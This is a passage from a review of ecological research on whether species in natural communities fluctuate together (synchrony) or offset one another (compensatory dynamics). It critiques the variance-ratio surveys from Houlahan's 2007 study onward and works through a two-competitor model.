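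Ghosh, Sheppard and colleagues dealt with the shortage of data partly by limiting their *Ceratium* analysis to areas with more than 35 years of data for every species. They also defined the tails broadly. In the plankton analysis, each tail contains about a third of the years if two species are perfectly correlated. In a separate analysis of 35 years of aphid flight dates, each tail was half of the distribution, because the records were shorter. Wider tails give steadier estimates, but they include many years that are not extreme. Comparing the better half of years with the worse half could miss species that collapse together once in twenty years.

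Pooling many estimates of asymmetry helps only if they tend to have the same sign. Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Tail‐dependent spatial synchrony arises from nonlinear driver–response relationships*, studied kelp at many places along the California coast. Averaged over all pairs of places, kelp was no more synchronous in one tail than in the other. Yet some stretches of coast had strong left-tail association and others had strong right-tail association, a pattern far too clear to be due to chance. These opposite asymmetries cancelled in the overall average, as opposite covariances do in VR.

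The largest application to whole communities so far is *Synchrony and Tail-Dependent Synchrony Have Different Effects on Stability* (Ghosh, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), which used records of at least 20 years for 2,668 communities (1,954 on land and 714 in fresh water) from seven taxonomic groups. On land, synchrony in the extremes was a more important predictor of a community's stability than overall synchrony. In fresh water, only overall synchrony explained any of the variation in stability.

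Twenty years is too short to judge the tails of a single community with confidence, but random errors partly average out over nearly two thousand communities. A more serious problem, which also applies to φ, is that some relationship between synchrony and stability follows from arithmetic. Arithmetic alone does not explain why the result differed between land and fresh water, but there were fewer freshwater communities, so a weak effect would have been harder to detect there.

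## The 2007 survey of 41 communities

A single community may be synchronous or compensatory for reasons specific to it, so finding out which pattern is more common requires studying many communities. The best-known attempt is *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*, by Houlahan and 17 co-authors. Two years after it was published, Gonzalez and Loreau called it the most extensive review of compensatory dynamics so far.

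Population ecologists had long disagreed about what controls the abundance of a single species. Some stressed crowding, which slows a population's growth, and others stressed outside conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Houlahan's team extended the question to communities, asking whether a species' abundance changes from year to year mainly because its competitors become more or less common or because most species respond to the weather in the same way.

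They concluded that species in natural communities tend to covary positively, and inferred from this pattern that the weather matters more than competition for year-to-year changes in abundance. The inference depends on the pattern, but the pattern could be real even if the inference is wrong. Much of the later dispute was about the inference, including an objection based on neutral models and the simulations by Ranta and colleagues, to which Houlahan, Cottenie and colleagues (2008) replied in *The utility of covariances*.

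### From neutral theory to 31 positive results

Hubbell's neutral theory partly motivated the survey. The theory assumes that total abundance is constant, which implies a variance ratio (VR) of 0. Houlahan's team also made a looser prediction, independent of neutral theory, that VR should be below 1 if competition drives most year-to-year changes.

A community with a VR of 0.5 fails the test of a constant total but fits the looser prediction. The US Forest Service's online catalogue gives *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities* a different abstract, which covers only the test of a constant total. It mentions 36 communities instead of 41 and concludes that few were consistent with the zero-sum assumption. This is a much weaker finding than mostly positive covariance, because any variation in the total violates a strict zero-sum assumption.

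The 41 data sets covered various groups of plants and animals at a range of spatial scales. According to Gonzalez and Loreau, Houlahan's team used VR to measure covariance within each community, so the main result is a count of how many communities had a VR above 1 and how many had one below 1.

Gonzalez and Loreau report that 31 of the 41 data sets had VR values "greater than zero". This must be a slip, because VR is above zero in any community whose total fluctuates. If the count refers to the summed covariance, for which zero is the dividing line, then that covariance was positive in 31 communities (76%) and negative or zero in the other ten.

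### What a sign test can repair

Gonzalez and Loreau object that Houlahan's team did not test whether any of these VRs differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. In short records, chance alone can move the VR far from 1. By Schluter's test, a ten-year record of independent species can easily have a VR anywhere between 0.37 and 1.88, and even with thirty years the range is 0.61 to 1.47. Some of the 31 positive results could therefore have come from communities of independent species.

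A sign test can show whether chance explains the results as a whole. It uses only whether each VR is above or below 1, and treats the 41 communities as independent coin tosses. If species were independent everywhere, about half of the communities should have a VR above 1, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 31 to 10, in either direction, would be 0.0015. The result would still be significant at the 5% level if three of the 31 communities with a VR above 1 had really had a VR below 1, but not if four had.

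The assumption of an even split slightly overstates how often independent species would produce a VR above 1. VR cannot fall below 0 but can rise far above its average of 1, so more than half of its values must lie below the average. In a species-rich community of independent species, the probability of a VR above 1 is about 44% with ten years of data and 47% with thirty. If it were 44% in every community, the probability of 31 or more positive results would drop from 0.0007 to 0.00004.

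The sign test is also less affected by persistence than tests of single communities are. Slow swings in unrelated species can push a community's VR far from 1, but they don't favour synchrony over compensation, so a survey of such communities would not show an excess of VRs above 1.

However, the test treats the communities as independent evidence, and some of them probably were not. Gonzalez and Loreau mention more than one data set from Portal, for example. A severe drought can reduce both plants and insects at a site, so two data sets from one site are weaker evidence about nature in general than two from different continents. If the 41 data sets were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, with 15 positive, the probability would be 0.04. With 16, of which 12 were positive, it would be 0.08, and the result would no longer be significant.

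Even a highly significant sign test does not show how common compensation is. If every synchronous community has a VR above 1, every compensatory one has a VR below 1, and communities of independent species are split evenly, then very different mixtures of the three types can produce the same number of VRs above 1.

| Synchronous communities | Communities of independent species | Compensatory communities | Expected number with VR above 1 |
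|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| 26 | 10 | 5 | 31 |
| 31 | 0 | 10 | 31 |

Compensation does not occur in the first mixture, but in the last it occurs in a quarter of communities, which is too many to call it rare. Distinguishing the mixtures requires a null model for each community. A later study of birds, *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages*, used such models and found mostly positive and random associations, which is closest to the first mixture.

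A count of signs also gives a VR of 1.05 the same weight as a VR of 5. Because VR is a net figure dominated by abundant species, it can be above 1 even when many of a community's rarer species compensate. The sign test is good evidence that positive covariance is more common than negative covariance in communities like these 41, but it is not evidence that most species pairs are synchronous or that the synchrony is strong.

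### Well-known cases of compensation

The Portal data in the survey did not include the small mammals, although Gonzalez and Loreau consider these one of the best examples of competition producing compensatory dynamics. The omission is surprising because Ernest, who has studied the Portal rodents for many years, was one of the 18 authors.

Including the rodents might have strengthened the pattern, because their covariances were positive on balance when measured in numbers of animals, though negative when measured in energy use. The survey would have had 32 positive results out of 42 with counts and 31 with energy use, and neither total changes the conclusion. The more serious problem is that the sign of the rodents' result depended on the unit of measurement, which may also be true of other communities whose members differ greatly in size.

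Other well-known cases come from grassland. Gonzalez and Loreau also cite a 24-year study in Inner Mongolia, in which Bai and colleagues found that groups of plants with different growth forms compensated as rainfall between January and July varied. In 207 grassland plots in Minnesota, Tilman and colleagues found negative correlations between species that helped to steady the total. They had planned the number of species in each plot, so these plots would not have belonged in a survey of natural communities.

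Examples like these prove that compensation exists, but it can still be rare. They are a poor guide to how often it occurs, because ecologists are more likely to cite communities that show it. Houlahan's team counted communities whether or not they showed compensation, which is the main advantage of a survey. Seven more communities, all with a VR below 1, would be needed to make the sign test non-significant at the 5% level.

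A survey can be unrepresentative even if no one picks communities for their results, because long records exist only where someone has kept counting, and some kinds of community are easier to count than others. Gonzalez and Loreau recommend adding palaeoecological data, from remains such as those preserved in sediment, and plankton records from large lakes. These would extend the range of timescales in both directions, since sediments can cover centuries and plankton can go through many generations in a year.

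### Timescale and area

The survey used one covariance per community for all timescales, which can hide compensation in two ways. First, it can hide compensation within a year. Algae in Lake Constance compensated in summer and autumn, but a yearly total adds these months to the rest and leaves only the differences between years. Gaedke, who worked on the Lake Constance data with Vasseur, also co-authored the survey.

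Houlahan's team can reply that they asked about changes from year to year, and that compensation within a season does not answer that question. This is a good defence of the pattern, but it means the title is too broad. A plankton community that compensates every summer but is synchronous from year to year has compensatory dynamics, even if annual data cannot show them.

Slow trends that species share could hide year-to-year alternation between them. But opposite trends can also hide synchrony, so a survey would count the invented species D and E, for example, among the negative results.

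Valencia and colleagues found that trends in their plant data sets hid synchrony more often than they created it. If the same is true of the 41 communities, the survey understated how often species' populations rise and fall together from year to year.

The size of the area can matter as much as the timescale. Plants compete mainly with close neighbours, but a drought affects a whole region. Suppose local competition gives two species a covariance of −4 in each small plot, these local fluctuations are unrelated between plots, and shared weather adds +1. In a single plot, the total is −3, so the species compensate.

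Suppose an ecologist adds up the counts from 100 such plots. The local fluctuations are independent between plots, so their covariances add up to −400. The weather is the same everywhere, so one species' response to it in each plot covaries with the other species' response in all 100 plots. These 10,000 combinations each contribute +1, so the covariance of the two species' total counts is 10,000 − 400 = +9,600. The covariance is positive with as few as five plots.

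A survey of large areas could therefore find synchrony almost everywhere even if neighbouring plants routinely compensated. Most of the 150 grassland plots that Zhao and colleagues analysed had a VR below 1, which fits this idea, though differences between grasslands and other communities could also explain the contrast with the 2007 survey. Houlahan's team used data from a range of scales, which makes it less likely that large areas alone produced their result. Positive covariance at a large scale correctly describes how the regional totals behave, but it may not hold within a square metre.

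### Similar species and shared counting errors

Ecologists usually count similar species together, such as birds in a survey or animals of a certain size in a plankton net. Similar species are likely to compete for the same food, but they are also likely to suffer in the same cold spring. If this shared response to the environment is stronger than the effect of competition, grouping similar species favours positive covariance.

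Barraquand and colleagues therefore suggest looking for compensation between functional groups more often than within them. They point out that van Klink and colleagues found less synchrony among beetles that differed more in function. They also recommend long timescales, above about five years where seasonal climate is the main driver. These recommendations contradict earlier advice to study closely related species on timescales shorter than a season, before the shared seasonal driver makes them synchronous. Barraquand and colleagues explain that the earlier advice came partly from work on plankton, whose short generations allow competition to take effect within weeks.

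A single covariance calculated from annual counts of one group follows neither recommendation. This limits what the 41 communities can represent, but their positive covariances are still real. If a farmer's pasture contains only grasses, synchrony among those grasses affects the farmer regardless of how shrubs fluctuate.

Counting errors are a more direct threat because they can make species appear synchronous when they are not. A light trap catches more moths of nearly every species on warm nights, and an experienced observer hears more birds of every kind than a beginner. If conditions or observers differ between years, the recorded numbers of all species rise and fall together.

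Small counting errors are enough to distort the variance ratio (VR). Suppose a community has twenty species, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and they compensate perfectly, so the total is always 2,000 and the true VR is 0. Each year, however, the observers overcount or undercount every species by the same percentage, which varies between years with a standard deviation of 10%.

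The recorded total now has a standard deviation of 200 and a variance of 40,000. The error raises each species' variance only from 900 to 1,009, so the species' variances sum to 20,180. The recorded VR is 40,000/20,180, or 1.98, so the survey would count a perfectly compensatory community as synchronous. If the species were independent, the same error would raise their VR from 1 to 2.88. Shared errors have such a large effect because they add up across species, while the species' own fluctuations partly cancel.

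Errors that are independent for each species add to the variances but not, on average, to the covariances, so they pull VR towards 1 without changing whether it tends to be above or below 1. Some errors look like compensation. If an observer records some individuals of one species as another, the first species' count falls as the second's rises. A trap that holds only one animal has a similar effect, because a captured mouse keeps other animals out.

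The best defence of the pattern is that the 41 data sets covered different kinds of organism, so no single counting error affects them all. Warm nights and an observer's hearing can affect some animal counts, for example, but not the weight of clipped plants. But each method can have its own error that affects many species at once. The sign test cannot detect such errors, because it assumes that a community's recorded covariance differs from its true covariance only by chance.

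Repeated counts can remove part of the problem. If two teams count the same community separately each year, an ecologist can calculate the covariance between one species in the first team's counts and another species in the second team's. Errors that affect only one team then no longer create a covariance between species, while real shared fluctuations remain. Errors common to both teams, such as undercounts in a cold season, when animals are less active and harder to find, would still look like synchrony.

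## What surveys since 2007 have found

Within a year of the 2007 survey, Valone and Barber had also calculated variance ratios at many sites for several groups of organisms. They too found more positive than negative covariance, as Hallett, Hsu and colleagues note in *Biotic mechanisms of community stability shift along a precipitation gradient*. Later surveys were more specialised, and their results differ. Lake zooplankton and land vertebrates mostly rise and fall together, but in small plots of American grassland compensation is more common than synchrony.

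### Zooplankton in 54 lakes

In *Synchronous dynamics of zooplankton competitors prevail in temperate lake ecosystems*, Vasseur, Fox and colleagues (2014) compiled records of crustaceans from 58 sites in 54 lakes, nearly all in North America. The records averaged 17 years, and a typical site had 27 species. They calculated the wavelet modulus ratio, which ranges from 0 (perfect compensation) to 1 (perfect synchrony), for every tenth day and for timescales from about a month to a decade.

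For comparison, they gave each species a random phase 1,000 times and recalculated the ratio each time. If the real ratio was above the median of the 1,000 randomized ratios, they classed the lake as synchronous at that date and timescale. Otherwise, they classed it as compensatory. Of about 1.1 million combinations of site, date and timescale, 85.8% were synchronous and 14.2% compensatory.

The 14.2% counts every combination whose ratio fell below the median of its randomised ratios, whether or not the difference was significant. Testing so many combinations for significance would have taken about a million randomisations for each one, which was not feasible. Independent species would fall below the median half the time, so if 28.4% of the combinations came from independent species and the rest were synchronous, 14.2% would count as compensatory although no species compensated. The evidence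 for synchrony is firmer, because in 79% of cases the real ratio was higher than all 1,000 randomised ones.

Synchrony prevailed in every region on the annual timescale, as expected where temperature, food and predators all follow the seasons. It was also more common than compensation on shorter and longer timescales. The share of lakes compensating together was not significant at any date on any timescale. Lakes near Sudbury in Ontario and lakes in Canada's Experimental Lakes Area both had periods of compensation on timescales longer than a year, but at different times. Vasseur and colleagues suggest that the causes of compensation are local, while the causes of synchrony act across whole regions. But chance would produce the same scatter, so some of this local compensation may be random.

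Competition among zooplankton may also be intense for only a short part of the season. Most of the lakes were sampled too rarely to show what happened in those weeks, so the survey is weaker evidence about fast compensation than about fluctuations over a year or more.

Synchrony in these lakes was often far from perfect. A modulus ratio of about 0.4 separated synchronous from compensatory results. At that ratio, the total fluctuates with 40% of the amplitude it would have under perfect synchrony, and so with 16% of the variance. A lake can therefore count as synchronous and still have a fairly steady total.

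### Grassland plots in North America

Hallett and colleagues studied plants at nine grassland sites with records of at least nine years. Using 10,000 sets of cyclic shifts, which preserve persistence, they found that VR was significantly below 1 at five sites. At the usual 5% level, nine sites with independent species would produce 0.45 significant results on average, so chance is unlikely to explain five.

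In 2020 Zhao and colleagues recalculated VR for 150 individual plots at six of the nine sites. The values ranged from 0.08 to 1.98, and 109 of them (72.7%) were below 1. Because the VR scale is asymmetric, slightly more than half of the plots, or roughly 83, would fall below 1 even if species fluctuated independently, but 109 is well above that.

The 150 plots are not independent, because those at one site share the same weather and many of the same species. Jornada, in the New Mexico desert, has 47 of them. Zhao and colleagues call their p-value of less than 0.001 "nominal" for this reason. If each site counted once, even six sites that all leaned towards compensation would give a p-value of 0.03.

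A low VR in these grasslands mainly reflects how a few common plants vary. Hobbs and colleagues found that the dominant species at Jasper Ridge were highly asynchronous, yet most species there did better in wetter years. Sasaki and Lauenroth removed the dominant species from plots on the Short Grass Steppe, another of the nine sites. Covariance then tended to be more positive, as rare species appeared together in wet years and disappeared afterwards. Hallett and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that dominant species produce much of the negative covariance. The survey therefore does not show that most pairs of grassland species compensate.

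Some of the compensation may also come from lasting increases in some species and declines in others, since neither analysis removed trends. Valencia and colleagues found that such trends hid synchrony more often than they created it.

The length of the record also affects measured synchrony. *Short time series obscure compensatory dynamics in ecological communities* (Luo, Hallett and colleagues, 2025) uses models of competing species to show that competition reduces synchrony over long timescales but increases it over short ones. Synchrony should therefore tend to fall as a record gets longer, and data from more than 2,000 plant community time series are consistent with this. A survey of ten-year records could report mostly synchrony in communities that would look compensatory after forty years. However, a longer record gives slow compensation time to appear but also gives one species more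 time to replace another for good, and these two effects would require correcting a survey in opposite directions.

### Do more species mean more compensation?

Valencia and colleagues compared plant communities around the world in *Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability* (2020), and found that synchrony was more important to stability than the number of species. But low synchrony can come from averaging as well as from compensation.

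In 2022, Zhao and colleagues separated the averaging effect from the compensatory effect and compared each with the number of species. They used data from the nine grassland sites and from two long-term experiments in Minnesota in which researchers had set the number of species in each plot.

Sites with more species had steadier totals, and averaging accounted for most of this. The averaging effect rose clearly with the number of species (p = 0.002), but the compensatory effect did not (p = 0.32). In the experiments, the compensatory effect either fell as species were added or rose only slightly, while the averaging effect again rose strongly.

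Compensation still occurred, and sites with more of it had steadier totals (p = 0.009), but species-rich grasslands did not compensate much more than species-poor ones. The paper's title contrasts averaging with compensatory dynamics as explanations for the link between diversity and stability, and does not imply that compensation is rare.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated where the compensation came from. At each of the nine sites, they paired each species with neighbours from other plots. Plants in different plots experience the same weather but do not compete, so any covariance between them probably comes from the environment. They used the difference between this covariance and the covariance within a plot to estimate the effect of interactions. They found considerable compensation from both the environment and interactions.

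### Birds within and between guilds

A guild is a group of species that use similar resources in a similar way, such as birds that pick insects from leaves. If competition causes compensation, compensation should be easiest to find within guilds. *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* tested this with 19 censuses of breeding birds, mostly from European forests, that ran for 10 to 57 years.

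| Tests | Positive association | No clear association | Negative association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole assemblages, numbers of birds | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| Whole assemblages, presence or absence only | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Single guilds, numbers of birds | 58% | 22% | 20% |

Dividing the birds into guilds revealed compensation only among omnivores, such as crows, for which 83% of the results were negative and none were positive.

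These are percentages of tests, not of bird assemblages. The first row combines six tests on each of the 19 assemblages, so the same birds can count as positively associated in one test and negatively associated in another. The null models for numbers of birds also differ from those used with VR, because they distribute individuals among species and years in proportion to each species' total and each year's total. If every species doubled in good years, the observed counts would match the null model even though VR would be high. These null models also don't preserve persistence, which may be one reason so few tests on numbers of birds found no clear association.

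Barraquand and colleagues looked for compensation within and between guilds in the 35-year record from the reserve on Arcachon Bay. They calculated the Gross index (η) separately for the cold and warm seasons. Within both waders and waterfowl, most values of η were positive, including all the significant ones.

Total numbers in the two guilds, waders and waterfowl, were positively correlated in the warm season but negatively correlated in the cold season. Migrants fill the reserve in winter, so more waders may leave less room for waterfowl. The negative correlation was not significant, although it appeared both before and after 2006, when managers lowered the water levels. A comparison of only two groups has little statistical power, so the data neither establish winter compensation nor rule it out.

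An index for the whole community can miss even perfect compensation between guilds. The reserve has 26 species of waders and 17 of waterfowl. Suppose all 43 species have the same variance, the species within each guild move in perfect step, and the two guilds always move in opposite directions. The correlation between the guilds is −1, but because there are nine more wader species than waterfowl species, the community total rises and falls with the waders. VR is 9²/43, or 1.88, and η is +0.21, because 26 species rise with the rest of the community and only 17 move against it. By both indices, the community would count as synchronous.

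Barraquand and colleagues also compared cormorants with herons and egrets, which compete with them for places to roost. The two groups were mostly synchronous on timescales of a year or less. They compensated consistently only on a timescale of about eight years, probably because of a slow shift from one group to the other. So knowing that species compete was not enough to predict compensation from year to year.

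### Vertebrates around the world

The largest survey of land vertebrates is by Picó and colleagues, who searched databases and the literature for communities counted annually for at least ten years. They obtained data on 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles from more than 300 studies. The records average 22 years, with a maximum of 87, and each covers between 2 and 46 species. They include rodents from Portal, which the 2007 survey had left out.

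They measured synchrony with the Loreau–de Mazancourt index (φ), the abundance-weighted version of η, and a third index, S, which is twice the sum of the covariances divided by the sum of the variances. S equals VR minus 1, so positive values indicate synchrony and negative values indicate compensation.

Picó and colleagues simulated three extreme cases to see what φ and η would be in communities of different sizes. Pairs of species had correlations between −0.1 and +0.1 in the first case, and between 0.9 and 1 in the second. In the third, correlations were 90% of the way to the most negative value possible for that number of species. They simulated 200 communities of each size and type, each for 200 time steps.

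The real communities mostly had higher values of φ and η than the simulated ones with weak correlations, and S was mostly above 0. All three measures therefore indicate that synchrony predominates.

The simulations are more informative about the communities as a group than about any one of them, because the published bands show the uncertainty of the average simulated community. A single 22-year record would vary far more by chance, so a community above the band is not necessarily significantly synchronous.

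For φ, the comparison also partly favours synchrony. All simulated species had the same mean abundance, although their variances differed. In many real communities a few species account for most of the variance, which raises φ even if the species are independent. S does not have this problem, because it is zero whenever the covariances sum to zero. The mostly positive values of S are therefore stronger evidence of synchrony than the high values of φ.

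Picó and colleagues then combined φ with η to distinguish four types of community.

| Average correlation (η) | Total strongly stabilised (low φ) | Total less stabilised (high φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| Negative | Rare | A few communities, each with few species and one dominant |

The average correlation was positive in 104 of the 124 communities (84%). In the largest group, species tended to rise and fall together, but their total was steady relative to their individual fluctuations. Averaging produces this pattern in communities with many species. The earlier example of twenty species with a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs falls in this group, with a φ of 0.145 and an η of 0.26.

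Classic compensation, in which negative correlations strongly stabilise the total, would be in the lower left of the table. It was very rare and occurred only in communities with few species. This is partly expected, because negative correlations are harder to achieve with more species. In the most compensatory simulations, η would be −0.9 for two species with equal variances, −0.67 for ten and −0.37 for fifty.

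The communities in the lower right show why a negative correlation may do little for stability. Suppose a common species has a standard deviation of 10, a rarer one has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.8. The variance of the total is 100 + 4 − 32 = 72, compared with 144 under perfect synchrony, so φ is 0.5 even though the two species usually move in opposite directions.

The survey has the same bias towards similar species as the 2007 one. Picó and colleagues point out that this could exaggerate synchrony, particularly in communities with few species. But they found synchrony in both small and large communities, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole result.

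### How the index changed the causal model

Picó and colleagues also fitted structural equation models, which are sets of linked regressions, to find out why some communities are steadier than others. They used the 103 communities with enough data on climate and lifespan. Each arrow in these models runs from one variable to another, and its coefficient is the change in the second variable, in standard deviations, when the first rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying the coefficients along a chain of arrows gives the indirect effect of the first variable on the last.

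In their starting model, the number of species affected stability only through synchrony. They fitted it six times, using φ, η and S, each calculated with and without long-term trends, and added any arrows that tests showed were missing. The versions that kept trends gave these results.

| Measure of synchrony | Effect of more species on synchrony | Direct effect of more species on stability | Total effect of more species on stability | Variation in stability explained |
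|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Lower | None | +0.17 | 31% |
| S | Higher (+0.45) | +0.29 | +0.20 | 27% |
| η | Slightly higher | Positive | +0.22 | 26% |

The number of species (S) has an effect of 0.45 on synchrony, and synchrony has an effect of −0.21 on stability. The indirect effect of S on stability is therefore 0.45 × (−0.21), or −0.09. Adding the direct effect of 0.29 gives a total of 0.20.

Communities with more species had steadier totals under every measure of synchrony. When synchrony is measured with φ, additional species appear to stabilise the total by making the community less synchronous. When it is measured with S, they make the community more synchronous, which slightly reduces stability, but they also have a larger direct stabilising effect.

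The two explanations seem incompatible because the indices define synchrony differently. Adding species to a community with weak positive correlations lowers φ and raises S, as in the earlier example. φ includes the benefit of averaging in synchrony, while S excludes it, so that the benefit appears as a direct effect of the number of species. The models therefore support a stabilising effect of averaging, but the change of sign is not evidence that vertebrates in large communities respond to each other differently.

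Removing trends weakened the link between synchrony and stability. With φ, the explained variation in stability fell from 31% to 24%. With S, the effect of synchrony shrank from −0.21 to −0.13 and was no longer significant. The synchrony indices had therefore partly measured long-term change, such as one species slowly declining while another increased.

Some results did not depend on the index. Communities of longer-lived species were steadier (an effect of 0.28 in the model with φ), and so were communities in cooler or wetter places. Temperature and rainfall both fall towards the poles, with opposite effects on steadiness, so latitude made little difference overall. But the "number of species" in these models is the number that researchers chose to monitor, which may be far below the number present. The models are therefore a more reliable guide to what happens as more species are added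 to a count than to what would happen if a place lost species.

### How rare is compensation?

Depending on the survey, the results are shares of communities, plots, tests, or combinations of lake, date and timescale. For yearly data, the table below gives the timescale as two years and longer.

| Survey | Organisms | Timescale | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houlahan and colleagues | 41 communities of plants and animals | 2 years and longer | VR | Positive covariance in 31 |
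| Vasseur and colleagues | Zooplankton at 58 sites | 1 month to 10 years | Wavelet modulus ratio | 14.2% of combinations below the null median |
| Hallett and colleagues | Plants at 9 grassland sites | 2 years and longer | VR | Significantly below 1 at 5 sites |
| Zhao and colleagues (2020) | Plants in 150 grassland plots | 2 years and longer | VR | Below 1 in 72.7% |
| *Null model analyses* | 19 assemblages of breeding birds | 2 years and longer | Three indices of association | 33% of tests on numbers negative |
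| Barraquand and colleagues | Waders and waterfowl in one reserve | 2 years and longer | η | Positive within guilds; negative between them in winter, but not significantly |
| Barraquand and colleagues | Cormorants, herons and egrets | About 8 years | Wavelet modulus ratio | Compensation between groups |
| Picó and colleagues | 124 vertebrate communities | 2 years and longer | Weighted η | Negative in 16% |

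If compensation means that a community's covariances are negative on balance, it is common in grassland plots and uncommon among land vertebrates. It occurred in at most ten of the 41 communities (24%) in the 2007 survey. Under this definition, "uncommon" is more accurate than "rare", at least before any test against chance.

Under a stricter definition that requires a significant result, compensation occurred at over half of the nine grassland sites. The lake survey provides no comparable figure because it only compared each ratio with a median. Compensation is very rare among vertebrates if the definition also requires it to have a large effect on the total, as in the classic case described by Picó and colleagues.

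Compensation looks much more common if the definition includes averaging. Gresse and colleagues treat asynchrony and averaging as the two parts of compensatory dynamics, and conclude that these dynamics are important in dryland plants. Nearly any community with several species will show some compensation under this definition, so their conclusion does not contradict a survey that finds mostly positive covariances.

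Diaz and Ernest measured the replacement of lost species at Portal. None of the percentages in the table shows how often such replacement happens, because measuring it requires a comparison with places where the species are still present.

### Why grassland plots differ

The choice of index does not explain why grassland plants compensate and vertebrates mostly do not. S was mostly positive in the vertebrate survey, so VR was mostly above 1, whereas VR was below 1 in most grassland plots. Both surveys used yearly data. Record length is not an obvious explanation either, since the vertebrate records averaged 22 years and those from the six grasslands ranged from 11 to 30.

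The size of the area sampled is a more likely reason. The plots covered a square metre or less at five of the six sites and ten square metres at Konza Prairie. Zooplankton samples represent a lake or a large basin, and most vertebrates range over far more than a few square metres. Over these larger areas, shared weather can outweigh local competition, as in the earlier example of 100 plots. The bird censuses, which covered at least seven hectares each, offer some support, because in the tests on numbers of birds, positive associations were more likely in larger census plots.

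Zhao and colleagues also point out that a plot of one square metre holds few individuals of each species, so chance births and deaths matter more and make species fluctuate more independently. This could explain why plants in small plots are less synchronous than animals in large areas, but not why most plots had a VR below 1, because independent fluctuations only move VR towards 1. They suggest that compensation may contribute more to the link between diversity and stability in larger areas, where chance matters less. Combining data from neighbouring plots and recalculating VR would show whether compensation strengthens or weakens as the area grows.

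Seasons explain part of the difference between the grasslands and plankton. Botanists sampled the grasslands once a year, so their data leave out the seasonal rise and fall that most zooplankton share. But seasons don't explain all of it, because zooplankton were mostly synchronous even on timescales of more than two years, and researchers also counted the vertebrates only once a year.

Rainfall may also matter. Hallett and colleagues found lower variance ratios at sites where annual rainfall varied more, such as those in the arid Southwest and in California. They suggest that different plants do better in wet and dry years. The finding is tentative because it rests on only nine sites and has a p-value of 0.05. If it holds, the high share of compensating plots partly reflects which grasslands have long records.

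The contrast could also come partly from how people measure plants and animals. Compensation would be inevitable if botanists recorded each species' share of the ground and made the shares add up to 100%. Hallett and colleagues excluded such data, and in the records they kept, total cover could exceed 100% because leaves overlap. Shared counting errors could make animals look synchronous, and may also affect plant cover estimated by eye. If VR were consistently higher in cover data than in biomass data from the same plots, that would suggest such errors.

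## Why species fluctuate together, and what this says about competition

Houlahan's team found mostly positive covariances between species and inferred that competition matters less than shared weather. This inference is justified only if strong competition would have made the covariances negative, but a model of two competitors shows that strong competition does not always do so.

### Two competitors in the same weather

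Take two species that are alike in every respect, and let x₁ and x₂ be how far each is above or below its long-term average. Every year, each species keeps a fraction a of its own deviation, loses c times the other's deviation, and receives a random shock e from the weather:

x₁ next year = a·x₁ − c·x₂ + e₁

x₂ next year = a·x₂ − c·x₁ + e₂

Suppose a is 0.5 and c is 0.3. If species 1 is 10 animals above average and species 2 is at its average, then a year of ordinary weather leaves species 1 five above average and species 2 three below. The shocks have the same variance, σ², for both species, and the correlation between the shocks, ρ, measures how similarly the two species respond to the weather.

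Adding the two equations gives a rule for the sum of the deviations, and subtracting them gives a rule for the difference. The sum keeps a fraction a − c of its value each year, while the difference keeps a + c. Anything that keeps a fraction k of its value and receives fresh shocks of variance v settles at a variance of v/(1 − k²). The combined shocks have a variance of 2σ²(1 + ρ) for the sum and 2σ²(1 − ρ) for the difference, so

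variance of the sum = 2σ²(1 + ρ) / (1 − (a − c)²)

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / (1 − (a + c)²).

Because (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², the two species' own variances add up to half the total of these two. The variance ratio is therefore

VR = 2 × variance of the sum / (variance of the sum + variance of the difference).

Competition appears in the denominators and lowers VR in two ways. When both species are common, each pushes the other down, so their sum returns quickly to its average. When one is common and the other rare, the common one keeps the rare one down, so the imbalance lasts. A shared response to the weather appears in the numerators and raises VR.

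With a = 0.5, c = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, VR is 1.54. An ecologist surveying these species would count them as synchronous, but would be wrong to infer that competition is weak. If the shocks are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), VR drops to 0.55. Without competition, VR is 1 + ρ, so two species with a ρ of −0.45 also have a VR of 0.55. The same value can therefore come from species that compete and respond independently to the weather, or from species that don't interact but tend to do well in opposite conditions. For this reason, Tredennick and colleagues consider it impossible to measure the two causes from the covariances of abundances alone.

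VR is exactly 1 when

ρ = 2ac / (1 − a² − c²),

which is 0.45 in the example. It would be 0.14 if c were 0.1, and 0.68 if c were 0.4. A positive covariance therefore shows that the species' responses to the weather are similar enough to outweigh competition, however strong or weak that competition is.

Even this depends on a being positive. Fast-growing populations can overshoot, so that a year above average leads to a year below it, which makes a negative. With a = −0.5, c = 0.3 and uncorrelated shocks, VR is 1.45. Competition itself produces the synchrony here, because when both species are common, each adds to the other's crowding and they crash together.

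### The exchange with Ranta and colleagues

In *Detecting compensatory dynamics in competitive communities under environmental forcing*, Ranta, Kaitala and colleagues (2008) made the same argument with simulated communities, a year after the survey appeared. Negative covariance was absent from some of their strongly competitive communities and present in some that had no competition. They concluded that ecologists can infer little about competition from summed covariances unless they already know a good deal about the species and how their environment varies. They recommended fitting explicit models of competition to the time series.

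In their reply, Houlahan and colleagues asked what each of these two simulation results proves, and what both imply about how useful covariances are. The two-competitor model helps answer these questions.

Strong competitors can covary positively, but this does not mean that they usually do. For species that do not overshoot, competition lowers VR at any given ρ. If ρ were unrelated to the strength of competition, communities with strong competition would therefore tend to have lower VRs, and a survey with mostly high VRs would be some evidence that competition is weak. This evidence is weaker because ρ is likely to be highest where competition is strongest, since similar species tend both to compete and to do well or badly in the same weather.

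The simulations that produced negative covariance without competition are much less of a problem for the survey's finding that compensation is rare. They suggest that competition may not explain why some of the ten communities lacked positive covariance. If so, compensation through competition would be even rarer than the survey reported.

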